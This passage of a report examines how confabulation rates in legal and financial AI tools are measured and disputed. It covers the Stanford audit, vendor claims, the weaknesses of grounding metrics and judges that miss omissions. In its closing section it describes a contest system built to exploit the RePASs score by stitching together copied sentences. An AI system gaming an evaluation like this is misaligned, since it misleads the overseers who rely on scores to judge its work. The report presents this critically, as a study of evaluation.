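The system may well have improved, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that. If analysts overrode only outputs they had fully re-verified, they overrode about 15% of those in the first month (11.4 ÷ 78) and 27% in the fourth (6.1 ÷ 23). Part of that increase would come from analysts checking harder cases. Precision has the same weakness, because any false alarm that an analyst confirms without checking is recorded as a success. Guo and colleagues say that easier updates or changes in the analysts' behaviour may explain some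 of the trend.

A firm can measure more directly how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in the tool's answers. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, and the tool confabulates in 5% of its answers, about 1% of answers will still contain a confabulation after review (5% × 20%). If reviewers catch only half, 2.5% will. These estimates will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if reviewers know when they are being tested.

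Cost adds to the pressure to check less. With people reviewing every output, the system cost $48,200 a month, 7% more than the manual process. The projected savings of 26% and later 55% depend on cutting the analysts' work. Guo and colleagues plan to keep the weekly exercises and to audit a random 5% of low-severity outputs as review becomes lighter. A 5% audit of 1,000 outputs covers only 50, and finding no errors in them would still be consistent with an error rate of about 6%.

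### What official bodies ask for

No US body covered here sets a maximum confabulation rate. NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, lists suggested actions for measuring and managing risks. It takes its definition of generative AI from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

NIST's newer work on monitoring mostly documents what is missing. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues described best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent", based on three 2025 workshops and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants asked for agreed baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review, and complained of a shortage of reliable answers to check outputs against. According to one of the reviewed papers, such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. A firm that sets up the charts above will therefore have to choose and defend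 its own limits.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its December 2025 oversight report, says firms may want to monitor and log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the section substantially expands on the previous year's. FINRA presents these practices as things to consider, but its existing rules are binding and apply to generative AI as to any other technology. Rule 3110, for example, requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system.

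The next edition came out on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors and suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

Banks have less guidance on generative AI. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller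 of the Currency, one of the three agencies, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

A bank can still borrow the guidance's principles, such as setting performance thresholds, monitoring vendors' models as well as its own, and having independent experts challenge the results. Independent review suits confabulation well because the team that built a tool shouldn't be the only one labelling its errors.

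### When to warn, require review or withdraw

A firm should write its rules for action before launch, because withdrawing a tool is harder once people depend on it. The following triggers are a starting point.

| Action | When to take it |
|---|---|
| Warn users | A chart raises an alarm, or a rule that many answers rely on has just changed. |
| Require expert review before use | A fresh sample confirms the rise, or the question is of a type that the tool often gets wrong. |
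| Withdraw the function | A critical error recurs after a fix, reviewers miss too many planted errors, or the tool stops saving the records needed to check its answers. |

Warnings should name the answers affected, for example: "Answers about minimum capital ratios may use rules from before 1 April."

Some questions need review whatever the charts show. In the ComplianceNLP trial, analysts had to review the cases where the system's grounding was weakest: all Basel III documents, and all findings of high or critical severity that involved three or more cross-references.

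Critical errors are usually too rare to track on a weekly chart, so the firm should investigate each one as soon as someone reports it. It should also search the logs for other answers that used the same passage and tell the people who received them. If the cause was the old Rule 4.1, the search should cover every answer since 1 April that relied on it.

When the fixed questions show that a model update made the tool worse, the simplest response is to go back to the previous version. If the vendor no longer offers it, the firm can restrict the tool to the question types on which it still meets the firm's limits.

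Before restoring a function, the team should rerun the questions that failed and new variants of them, in case the engineers fixed only the reported examples. It can then restore the function with mandatory review, and lift that requirement once several weekly samples have returned to the baseline and reviewers are still catching planted errors.

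## Judging rates that vendors and researchers report

Das and colleagues tested a system that paired keyword search with GPT-5 on the GDPR. It confabulated in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers, or 10.7% of its answers if only contradicted claims counted. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these three rates, so a reader who sees a single percentage should ask how it was calculated before relying on it.

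1. Which product and version did the testers use, and when?
2. Did the system search for documents, receive the right document, or answer from its training alone?
3. Who chose the questions, and were they meant to be typical or hard?
4. What counted as an error, and how did the testers treat refusals?
5. Is the rate a share of claims, of answers or of something else?
6. Who labelled the answers, and did they have a stake in the result?
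7. How many questions were there, and how wide is the interval?

### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

Few published rates come with answers to all seven questions. An exception is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; preprint May 2024), a Stanford-led audit of commercial legal research tools. It covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve documents before they answer.

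The researchers assembled 202 questions: 80 general ones, such as bar exam questions; 70 about law that differs between jurisdictions or had changed; 30 asking for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 containing a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running all but one of them, so it could not pick questions after seeing which ones caused errors. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first labels, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4%, with a kappa of 0.77.

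An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. This definition is stricter than the one in *AgenticFinBench* because it also covers errors from outdated sources, such as Northmere's superseded minimum of 9.0%, but it is more lenient about true statements with no source.

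| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it rarely gave a full answer. It searches a collection of practice guides, which often lacked the law needed to answer.

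With 202 questions, the Wilson interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI's rate of 17%, and 27% to 40% for Westlaw's rate of 33%, so the gap between them is unlikely to be chance. But these intervals apply only to questions like those in the test. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to check the vendors' claims that retrieval had solved the problem, and they state that they were not estimating the rate for lawyers' everyday queries.

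Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so each had more room for an error. If errors were independent and equally common per word in both tools, Westlaw's rate in the last column would be about 31%. The difference in length could therefore explain about ten of the 23 percentage points between the two tools' rates.

The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents. All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but on only the questions that a tool answered, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. This is a rough closed-book control because Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4 but had its own instructions, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it guess more.

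The audit also compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find likely causes. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. In one case, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court decision *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held.

### What the vendors disputed

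The first version of the audit left out Westlaw's tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics objected to comparing a general research product from LexisNexis with a Thomson Reuters product built on how-to guides. The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the preprint came out, and the researchers ran the questions between 23 and 27 May. Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the Thomson Reuters product tested first. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports a rate of more than 34% for Westlaw, slightly above the 33% in the published article.

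LexisNexis used the audit in its marketing but also disputed it. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company advertised a rate of accurate answers more than three times that of Ask Practical Law AI. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly and that the company's own analysis found a much lower hallucination rate. He also said that the company had released an improved version in late April, after the tests.

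Much of this dispute was about the definition of hallucination. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, meaning that each link led to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, as the company had promised, but the answer was false.

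Thomson Reuters had made a similar claim. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, had said in an interview that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about invented cases and statutes. A tool that almost never invents cases can still make errors in a third of its answers. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later recommended the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications.

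Thomson Reuters responded to the updated audit by reporting its own accuracy figure of about 90%. It had tested the Westlaw tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a senior lawyer settling disagreements. The procedure is sound, but the company did not define accuracy or give a confidence interval in its reply, and outsiders can't check the questions.

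Dahn suggested that the audit included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. A different mix of questions could explain part of the gap between 90% and the audit's 42%, but probably not all of it, because Magesh and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on general research questions. Some of the rest may come from how accuracy is defined, since the 42% counts refusals and uncited answers as failures. Without those, Westlaw's tool was accurate 56% of the time.

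Vendors have since made more careful claims. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* used archived web pages to trace the changes. LexisNexis retitled a post about "hallucination-free" citations to promise "trustworthy" ones, and Thomson Reuters went from claiming to avoid hallucinations to claiming to reduce them. Harvey, a newer legal AI company, seems never to have promised a hallucination-free tool, and it published a benchmark in October 2024. It wrote in *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* that it still planned to add systems to detect and correct hallucinations in its more complex workflows. A buyer should ask whether a rate from such a benchmark covers those workflows.

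### Later tests of legal tools

The Stanford rates are for products as they were in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI's answers changed while the researchers were testing it, and LLRX calls the study outdated and criticises people who still cite it against vendors in 2026. Magesh and colleagues released half of the study's questions, with the tools' answers and the labels, and held back a random half in case models memorise the public ones. A law firm could still test its current tool on the released half, although a good score might partly reflect memorisation.

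*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2024 audit and shares an author with it. It tested the features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI that compare laws across all 50 US states. The test used 1,647 questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law contained a given provision, with an answer key taken from a compilation by Department of Labor attorneys. Lexis+ AI scored 64% and Westlaw 58%, compared with the 50% that answering yes every time would have scored.

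Comparing this 64% with the 65% from 2024 doesn't show whether Lexis+ AI has improved. The two tests covered different features, and only one used open-ended questions, on which a tool can't score 50% by always giving the same answer.

The overall scores also combine two kinds of error, which the table separates using the published counts of false positives. STARA is a research tool that some of the same authors helped build.

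| Tool | Accuracy | Found a provision that the key did not list | Missed a provision that the key listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 36% | about 6% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 6% | about 30% |
| STARA | 83% | 11% | about 6% |

Most of Lexis+ AI's errors were omissions, which could badly mislead a lawyer who relied on the survey being complete. Reporting a law that doesn't exist is a different fault, and Westlaw seems to have done that far more often. The conditions were not quite equal, because Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, and the researchers had to cut the context they gave Westlaw.

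The answer key also had errors. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent mistakes against the statutes, they found that many were provisions the government attorneys had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers lacked the resources to do the same for the commercial tools, so STARA's corrected 92% can't fairly be compared with those tools' 58% and 64%.

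The correction affected about 9% of the questions, or roughly 150. Applying the same changes to the other tools could move each score by up to nine points in either direction. Westlaw's score would probably rise, because it answered yes so often and most of the corrections changed a no to a yes. Lexis+ AI's score would probably fall. The 36% and 6% in the table would also change.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. All four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). With 200 questions, a gap that small is weak evidence for preferring one product over another.

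Accuracy, meaning a substantively correct answer with nothing incorrect in it, made up half of the weighted score, and two other criteria made up the rest, so the scores aren't confabulation rates either. None of the tools from the Stanford audit took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing, so the results don't cover the products most firms are likely to consider.

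Das and colleagues tested systems they had built themselves and could inspect. Across their eight combinations of search method and model, between 8% and 48% of answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim. They found similar patterns on 142 new questions written by legal experts, with high rates on questions that contained a false premise. Magesh and colleagues had instead found that accuracy was highest on such questions. Their scoring may explain part of the difference, because for these questions alone they marked a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

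*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, concludes that new evaluations appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that existing studies measure different tasks. Evidence is scarcer for finance, where no comparable independent audit of commercial tax or financial research tools seems to have been published. The nearest substitutes are tests such as *AgenticFinBench*, which evaluate general agents on financial tasks.

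### Leaderboards, consumer questions and surveys

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. Each model gets an article to summarise, and an automatic detector checks whether the summary agrees with the article. The model always has the right document, so the test can't detect a failed search or a superseded rule.

At best, a leaderboard rate estimates how often a RAG tool confabulates when it has sufficient context. In the earlier invented example, that rate was 3%, while the overall rate was 9.2%. For an analysis tool, a leaderboard may not give a good estimate even of the sufficient-context rate, because summarising an article is easier than combining a rule, an exception and a schedule.

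A reported rate also depends on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers who worked at Vectara, introduces a judge that uses hallucinations people have already marked in other models' summaries of the same article. Its labels agreed with human labels notably better than those of existing automatic methods. Vectara has since replaced the articles in its leaderboard with a larger and harder set. A model's rate may have risen between the two versions only because the articles changed, so anyone quoting a Vectara figure should give the version and date.

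In September 2026, the fintech firm Saturn reported that 57% of answers from 18 models to 121 consumer finance questions were wrong or incomplete. This isn't a confabulation rate, because it includes incomplete answers. Including them would raise the Stanford audit's figures from 17% to 35% for Lexis+ AI and from 33% to 58% for Westlaw. Counting incomplete answers is still useful, since they can harm a consumer who doesn't know what is missing. Saturn's figure also pools 18 models, so it isn't the rate for any one product, and consumers ask different questions from analysts.

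Surveys of finance staff measure what people have noticed or believe. Suppose a tool confabulates in 2% of its answers and each employee reads 50 answers a month. If employees recognised every error, about 64% of them would notice at least one in a month (1 − 0.98^50). If they recognised only half the errors, the figure would be about 39%. A survey could therefore show that most staff, or only a minority, had noticed confabulation when the tool's rate was 2% in both cases. Surveys are better for learning whether people check answers than for estimating how many answers are wrong.

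### Why incidents give no rate

Some confabulations become public because they cause trouble. In a US case that LLRX describes, an attorney defended faulty citations by quoting LexisNexis's marketing, including its assurance that linked citations were free of hallucinations. The attorney still had to pay $3,500 and report the matter to the Bar. This single case can't show how often Lexis+ AI made such errors.

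A large collection of incidents has the same limitation. Afane and colleagues refer to more than 400 court cases worldwide that involved citations or statutes fabricated by AI. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and nobody has that number. 400 cases would be one in 1,000 if there were 400,000 such filings, but one in 10,000 if there were four million.

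The count of incidents is also incomplete, because a confabulation is counted only if the user misses it, someone else catches it, and that person makes it public. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every citation in a court filing, but few people outside a bank will check an internal briefing on capital rules. A lack of reported incidents in finance is therefore poor evidence that the tools there are accurate.

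For the same reason, readers can't use incidents to rank products. Afane and colleagues note that most of the reported court cases involved consumer chatbots, not commercial legal platforms. This could be because the platforms are more accurate, because more people use the chatbots, or because professional users check more carefully.

### Which figures can be compared

The table gives error rates, so accuracy figures appear as the share that was not accurate.

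| Figure | Unit | Source of questions | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues: Lexis+ AI 17%, Westlaw 33% | Answer | 202 hard questions that researchers wrote or collected | A false statement, or a citation that doesn't support it |
| Thomson Reuters: Westlaw about 10% | Answer | Hundreds of real research questions, chosen by the company | Not defined |
| Afane and colleagues: Lexis+ AI 36%, Westlaw 42% | Yes-or-no answer | 1,647 questions on state unemployment insurance | Any disagreement with the official compilation, including omissions |
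| Das and colleagues: keyword search with GPT-5, 20.1% | Answer | 149 expert-checked questions on the GDPR | At least one unsupported or contradicted claim |
| Das and colleagues: the same system, 1.5% | Claim | The same 149 questions | An unsupported or contradicted claim |
| Vectara: varies by model | Summary | Articles supplied to the model | Disagreement with the article, according to a detector |
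| Saturn: 57% | Answer | 121 consumer finance questions | Wrong or incomplete |
| *AgenticFinBench*: 0.9% to 47.0% | Answer | 230 tasks based on real requests | At least one refuted claim with no support in the record |
| *K-FinHallu* field test: about 21.9% | Answer | Questions to a live Korean financial service | Experts' labels, including some refusals |

Comparisons within a row are mostly sound, because the systems answered the same questions and were scored under the same definition. Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than Westlaw's tool on the Stanford questions in spring 2024, and Das and colleagues' eight systems can be ranked. Comparisons within the Afane row need more care because of the query limits and the uncorrected answer key.

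Rates in rows from different studies can't be compared directly. The first and fourth rows look the most alike because both give the share of legal answers with some fault, but their questions come from different legal systems, and a true claim with no citation counts as incomplete in one and can count as an error in the other. The two Westlaw rates, 33% and 10%, come from different questions and perhaps use different definitions, so a reader can't average them or assume that the true rate lies between them. To choose between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI today, a firm would have to put its own questions to the current version of each and label both sets of answers by the same rules.

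## What factual-grounding tests cannot show

Most automatic checks of a RAG tool test whether its answers are grounded. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) points out that small models can run these tests with so little compute that developers use the results as a training signal. The tests don't need a correct answer written in advance, so a firm can run them on live questions as well as prepared ones. They also connect each claim to a passage that a person can open, and Deußer and colleagues consider this traceability the main benefit of retrieval in their compliance system. But an answer can get a high grounding score and still be a bad answer, and on some tests it can get a high score without being grounded.

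### Vague answers can score well

Gokhan and colleagues designed RePASs, a score for answers to regulatory questions, to accompany ObliQA. It has three parts:

- **Entailment (E).** For each sentence in the answer, a small model finds the passage sentence most likely to entail it. E is the average of these highest probabilities.
- **Contradiction (C).** The calculation is the same, but with the probability that a passage sentence contradicts the answer.
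- **Obligation coverage (O).** A classifier picks out the passage sentences that state obligations. O is the share of them that some sentence in the answer entails with a probability above 0.7.

The score combines them as follows:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) ÷ 3

Adding one and dividing by three keeps the result between 0 and 1. It would also give a score of 0.33 to an answer that has no connection to the passages and so gets zero on all three parts.

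Deußer and colleagues tested this score with a closed-book control. They had two small models answer questions with and without retrieved passages, and scored both sets of answers against the passages.

| Model | Passages given? | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
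| Teuken-7B | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

The closed-book answers cited nothing, misstated obligations and left out binding conditions, yet they scored only 0.011 lower than the answers with retrieval. The comparison is approximate because the closed-book runs covered 132 and 89 questions, compared with 150 with retrieval.

Retrieval raised Qwen's coverage by 0.132 and its entailment by 0.011, but it also raised contradiction by 0.108, which cancelled most of the gain in the score. An answer that states no specific provision contains little that the passages could contradict. For example, "Banks must hold adequate capital at all times" would probably match some sentence in Northmere's rulebook, while "Northmere's minimum was 9.5%" matches no single sentence, and a small model might classify it as contradicting the 8.5% in Rule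 4.1. Even answers written by experts have this problem. When Gokhan and colleagues scored them, contradiction came to 0.33, about four times the figure for closed-book Qwen.

Long lists can also score well. In Deußer and colleagues' comparison, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that listed nearly every obligation in the passages had the highest RePASs, 0.735. When all five models tested had the same plain instructions, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest entailment score and the highest contradiction score.

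The simplest remedy, which Deußer and colleagues recommend, is to publish a closed-book score next to the main one. If the two are close, the main score is not measuring grounding. They also report the score's three parts separately, which helps because the parts can move in opposite directions. In their control, only coverage clearly distinguished the two settings. DeepEval's faithfulness score, which rose when researchers removed the passages, has the same weakness, and *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* advises reading it alongside a measure of relevance to the question. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies software that filters doubtful claims out of answers, proposes counting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

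### Sources that are wrong, outdated or inapplicable

A grounding test checks an answer only against the retrieved passages, so it passes Northmere's superseded minimum of 9.0%. Current documents can cause the same error when the question is about the past. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) gives an example from French tax law, a question about the standard corporate tax rate for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2018. The correct rate was 33⅓%. A tool that searched only the current tax code found the right article but answered 25%, the rate since 2022. The current version of the article supports that figure but doesn't apply to 2018. The same model gave the right rate when the search selected the version in force on the date in question.

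Outdated documents can also lead a model to abandon correct answers, as in a study cited by *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). Telling the model explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models. The paper itself relies on a simple record of which document replaced which, and when. Such a record would catch Northmere's old Rule 4.1 because it supplies the end date missing from that copy.

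A list of text versions still misses some changes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a binding court decision can change how a provision operates while its wording stays the same. A firm would have to record those decisions too, and working out which provisions they affect takes legal judgement.

*AuditKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating AI systems, includes seven checks for regulated settings such as banking, none of which needs a model. They compare the record of a run with a dated snapshot of the document collection. One tests whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, and another tests whether the tool was allowed to retrieve them for that user. Each check returns a score or an explicit "unknown", which matters for undated documents because a firm shouldn't treat them as current by default.

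Factual-grounding tests don't detect errors in the source itself, such as a misprinted ratio in a bank's half-year report. The audit in *AgenticFinBench* deals with such errors by judging truth separately from grounding. A firm can do something similar for its most important figures by comparing the report with a source that wasn't copied from it, such as the bank's return to its regulator.

### Correct answers without support

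A true claim with no support fails a grounding test. A claim can also pass without depending on its source, because even a correct citation may have played no part in producing the answer (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). A tool that answers from its training instead of its sources will look reliable until the facts differ from what the model learned.

A tester can look for this by changing a source. Suppose the team edits a test copy of Rule 4.1 so that the general minimum is 8.7% instead of 8.5%. A tool that uses its sources should now give Northmere's minimum as 9.7%. If it still gives 9.5%, the figure probably came from the model's training.

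Correct answers without supporting sources seem to be common in consumer search. *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports on a New York Times test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. With the Gemini 3 model, 91% of the answers were accurate, but 56% of the correct answers had no source or one that didn't support them. If both figures describe the same set of answers, only about 40% were both correct and properly sourced.

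Comparing answers with a reference answer doesn't solve the problem either. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that, in a contest on scientific questions, unconstrained frontier models generally came closer to the reference answers by drawing on their training instead of the retrieved text. A team that relied on that comparison alone could choose the model that used its sources least.

### Missing exceptions and conditions

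Suppose the tool answers the Northmere question like this: "The bank's ratio was 11.8% at 30 June 2026. Rule 4.1 sets a general minimum of 8.5%." Both claims are correct and grounded, so the answer gets a perfect score. But it leaves out the extra percentage point under Rule 4.3, so a reader would calculate 3.3 points of headroom instead of 2.3.

Model judges are poor at noticing omissions. The best evidence comes from medicine, where three audits of AI-written clinical notes found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took notes they had checked against consultation transcripts, then removed a fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. Eight judge designs rated the flawed and original notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes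 with added or altered facts from the originals, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and automatically optimising the prompt did not make the usual kind of judge usable. Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "Is anything missing?" fails because an omission leaves no text to check. The weakness may be specific to machines, since physicians in a separate study they cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

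It helped to list the facts that the transcript established, then check the note for each one. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Even the single-prompt version missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission, so a firm can't yet leave this check to software.

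A compliance team can write the list in advance for test questions. The Northmere list would contain the general minimum in force on the date, the addition under Rule 4.3 and the bank's place on Schedule B. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a judge compares each answer with an authoritative one and marks it incomplete if it omits an essential condition. For example, "Yes, an appeal is allowed" is incomplete if the appeal must be filed within thirty days.

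Live questions have no such list. A model can draw one up from the retrieved passages, but it will omit Schedule B if the search didn't find it. Obligation coverage in RePASs has the same limit, because it counts only obligations that the search retrieved.

### True facts and unsound conclusions

Analysts often want a judgement as well as the facts behind it. In *AgenticFinBench*, quality scores fell from 89.44 on direct retrieval to 79.18 on the most complex tasks. In its case studies, agents struggled to explain how events affect profits or share prices, to compare figures on a consistent basis and to justify their conclusions. Checking claims one at a time will miss many of these faults.

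A model can find a fact and still not use it. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote a specific risk disclosure, such as a large settlement payment, for each of twelve US companies and inserted it into a filing. They measured how much the disclosure changed the model's estimated probability that investors should sell, compared with neutral text in the same place. They then lengthened the filing with unrelated material.

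In a 2,000-token filing, the disclosure raised the main model's sell probability by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, its effect was indistinguishable from that of neutral text, but even at 128,000 tokens the model could retrieve the disclosure for all twelve companies when asked. The same pattern appeared with real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports. In more capable models, the effect persisted in longer filings, and the largest open-weight model still showed an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens.

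Extended reasoning did not restore the effect, and repeating the disclosure word for word near the end did little. Summarising the filing in chunks removed the effect at every length, because the summaries left the disclosure out. Restating the relevant facts in a structured form immediately before asking for the judgement worked, raising the effect to 8.5 points at full length. That is more than twice the effect in the short filing, but the experiment doesn't establish how large the effect should be. Placing a risk directly before the decision could make a model overreact to it.

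### When a summary changes the decision

Many financial workflows use one model to summarise documents and another to judge them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how often the summary changes the judgement in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings-call transcripts from S&P 100 companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

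Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then read either the full document or the summary. It estimated the probability that the text pointed to a "bear", "neutral" or "bull" outcome for the share over the next quarter, with neutral covering returns between −5% and +5%. The researchers averaged three runs for each text and counted how often the summary's most likely label differed from the full document's. As a control, the model read the full document again.

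| What the model read | Label changed, quarterly reports | Label changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| An ordinary 20-point summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| The better of two such summaries, checked against the source | 20.3% | 18.5% |

About one judgement in ten changed when the model was rerun, so a single recommendation from it is already unreliable. With ordinary summaries, that rate tripled for quarterly reports and nearly tripled for calls. The result doesn't depend on one model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the decisions, the rates were 29.9% for quarterly reports and 25.9% for calls.

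The labels describe an outlook suggested by one document, and a move from "bull" to "neutral" counts as a change, so Klement overstates the changes by describing them as flips between "buy" and "sell". A change also does not prove that the summary led to a worse decision, because the study's main tests compared the labels with the model's own reading of the full text, not with human analysts or later returns.

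Missing context seems to explain some of the changes. Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed the label restored the original label in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when background or random facts were added instead.

A Lockheed Martin earnings call shows how this happens. Management described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as fluid and not yet quantifiable. It also warned that charges on older programmes did not rule out further problems. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The model given this summary chose "bull". Given another summary that kept both qualifications, it chose "neutral", as it had for the full transcript.

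Asking for context in the summary clearly helped with quarterly reports, but the small improvement on earnings calls could be due to chance. In the last method in the table, an agent compared two models' summaries with passages from the source and chose one. This did better than ordinary summaries on both kinds of document, but labels still changed about twice as often as on a rerun. A firm that uses summaries this way should run the same comparison on its own documents and send cases where the judgement changes to an analyst who has the full text.

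### Checkers with the same blind spots

If a judge reads only the passages that the tool retrieved, it can't see what the search missed. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all read the same passages. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, describes each system's output as the sum of three parts:

output = true value + shared error + own error

Comparing two systems' outputs can't detect a mistake that both make for the same reason. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the true value and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the errors specific to each system.

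Gun tested this on 15,600 annual reports, using four open-weight models to find numerical covenant thresholds, which are limits in loan agreements such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. The models read passages that software had selected by keyword, which made up about 12% of a typical document. Counting thresholds found in attached loan agreements, as well as in the main report, raised the share of filings that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

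The choice of whether to include attachments also affected a research finding, and a researcher who looked only at agreement would not have noticed. Disclosure of thresholds rose by about 13 points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when only the main reports were counted, but by under eight points when attachments were included.

Other models then read a sample of the filings in full. Gun estimates that about 5% of the filings that all four models had marked as having no threshold did contain one. The main sample included 16 such cases. Each resulted from a rule that the four models shared, such as how the software selected passages or which clauses the prompt asked for, and none from a model overlooking a clause in the text it was given.

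Even a judge from a different model family won't correct for shared inputs, so a firm should also have someone read the complete documents for a random sample of answers that every checker passed. Gun used Anthropic and OpenAI models to read the full documents, so the 5% could be too low if those models also missed some thresholds.

### Tuning a tool to the test

A score becomes less informative once developers start optimising for it, as happened early on in a 2025 contest that used RePASs. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes a system that deliberately exploited the score by copying the obligation sentences from the retrieved passages and joining them together. Its answers scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for human experts, though they often didn't address the question directly. Two other teams scored above 0.97, and Chasandras and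 colleagues suspect that systems with such scores exploited the measure too. Their own best system that wrote real answers scored 0.639.

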